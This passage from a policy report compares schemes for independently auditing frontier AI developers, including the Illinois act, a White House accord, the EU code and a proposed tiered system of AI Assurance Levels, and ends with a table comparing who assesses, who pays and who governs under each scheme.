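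Goodfire, by contrast, is a business with outside shareholders, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the Illinois act will bar it from hiring Goodfire as its auditor in 2028. OpenAI could still hire Goodfire, because the act does not cover an auditor's ties to the developer's competitors. An auditor partly owned by a rival might be too harsh on its client, or might learn things the rival would like to know.

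METR is the only organisation that appears in both companies' agreements. If either company names METR as its external auditor under the accord, METR's methods could become the model for the field before any law defines one. Its methods may deserve this, but accountants and aircraft test engineers might design the work differently, and neither group has comparable access.

### A proposal for levels of assurance

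The Frontier AI Auditing proposal of January 2026 is more complete than any rules adopted so far. Its auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine not just individual models but also how the company makes safety decisions, protects its systems and uses its models internally. They would check the company's claims and also judge its practices against outside standards, which the Illinois act hardly requires.

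The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, examines particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, the auditor would continuously verify the company's conduct, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

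The levels are meant to clarify what a favourable opinion means. At present, an evaluator who spends two weeks testing a model and one who spends six months inside the company can both describe their work as an independent assessment. If evaluators stated a level, readers would know how hard they had looked. For example, an AAL-1 audit might easily miss a document that the company had hidden, but an AAL-4 audit should find it.

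Readers could mistake an audit's level for a rating of the developer, though. The level rates the audit, so a company could have a thorough AAL-2 audit that found serious faults. A sales brochure that mentioned only the level would mislead many buyers. Auditors could reduce this risk by always reporting the level and the finding together.

Accreditation would also come in tiers. A firm able to carry out a short system audit would not automatically be allowed to do more demanding ones, which would require better security and a wider range of specialists. New firms could start with simpler work, so the field could grow without giving every firm the same standing. Tiers would also suit a shortage of auditors, since the few best teams could concentrate on the most advanced developers. Someone must still decide which firms enter the top tier first, and the people best able to judge may work for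 those firms or for the developers.

To limit that problem, the proposal includes an oversight body with members and money from outside the industry. Accountants must similarly be a minority on the board of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, although listed companies pay most of its budget. An AI oversight body funded by neither auditors nor developers would be freer to discipline both, but its funders could stop paying, whereas a compulsory levy continues from year to year. Illinois already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its act. A legislature could extend such a fee to pay for the audits as well, and let a public body choose the auditors.

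The proposal would also need clear liability rules, research into how to make AI systems easier to audit, and incentives strong enough to reach leading developers in every country. The incentives are the hardest part, because a developer that finds one country's audits too costly may be able to train its models in another.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the schemes on the five founding choices described at the start and lists any scheduled review dates.

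| Scheme | Who may assess | Exemption for early assessors | Who chooses and pays | Who governs | What a good result claims | Expiry or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Firms with "demonstrated competence" | No test to skip | Developer | State agency and attorney general | Substantial compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | No expiry; yearly state report from 1 January 2029 can recommend changes |
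| White House accord | Undefined | No test to skip | Developer | The signatories, with a federal task force | Controls work as intended | No expiry; task force's 120 days end in early 2027 |
| EU code | Evaluators with relevant expertise and security | No test to skip | Developer chooses; Commission can appoint its own experts | European Commission | The model's tested risks are acceptable | No expiry; Commission can revise it as standards emerge |
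| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Not yet settled | Government chooses | Commerce Department | No danger that justifies blocking the model | Not yet law |
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff | Chosen without a public test | Anthropic chooses; METR's policy is to take no fee | The two parties | Depends on the question studied | Lasts while both agree |
| OpenAI and four assessors | Staff of the four organisations | Chosen without a public test | OpenAI chooses; funding varies | OpenAI and each assessor | Findings within the agreed scope | OpenAI calls it a first phase |
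| Frontier AI Auditing proposal | Accredited firms, in tiers | Would depend on the accreditor | Would need a separate rule | Body with outside members and money | Stated by assurance level | Not yet adopted |

The column on exemptions is nearly empty because none of the adopted schemes has an examination. A scheme needs a grandfather clause only when it introduces an examination, and by then the first assessors will have several years' experience to offer instead of taking it. METR, the large accounting firms and anyone else who audits a developer in 2028 will be able to argue, with some justification, that they have already proved themselves in practice.

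Only the Illinois act sets a fixed date on which a public agency can recommend changes to the audit rules. The agency's first report is due on 1 January 2029, a year after the duty to hire an auditor begins. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and a developer has 30 days after receiving an audit to publish it. If developers hire their first auditors late in 2028, the agency may have to write its first recommendations before it has seen an audit.
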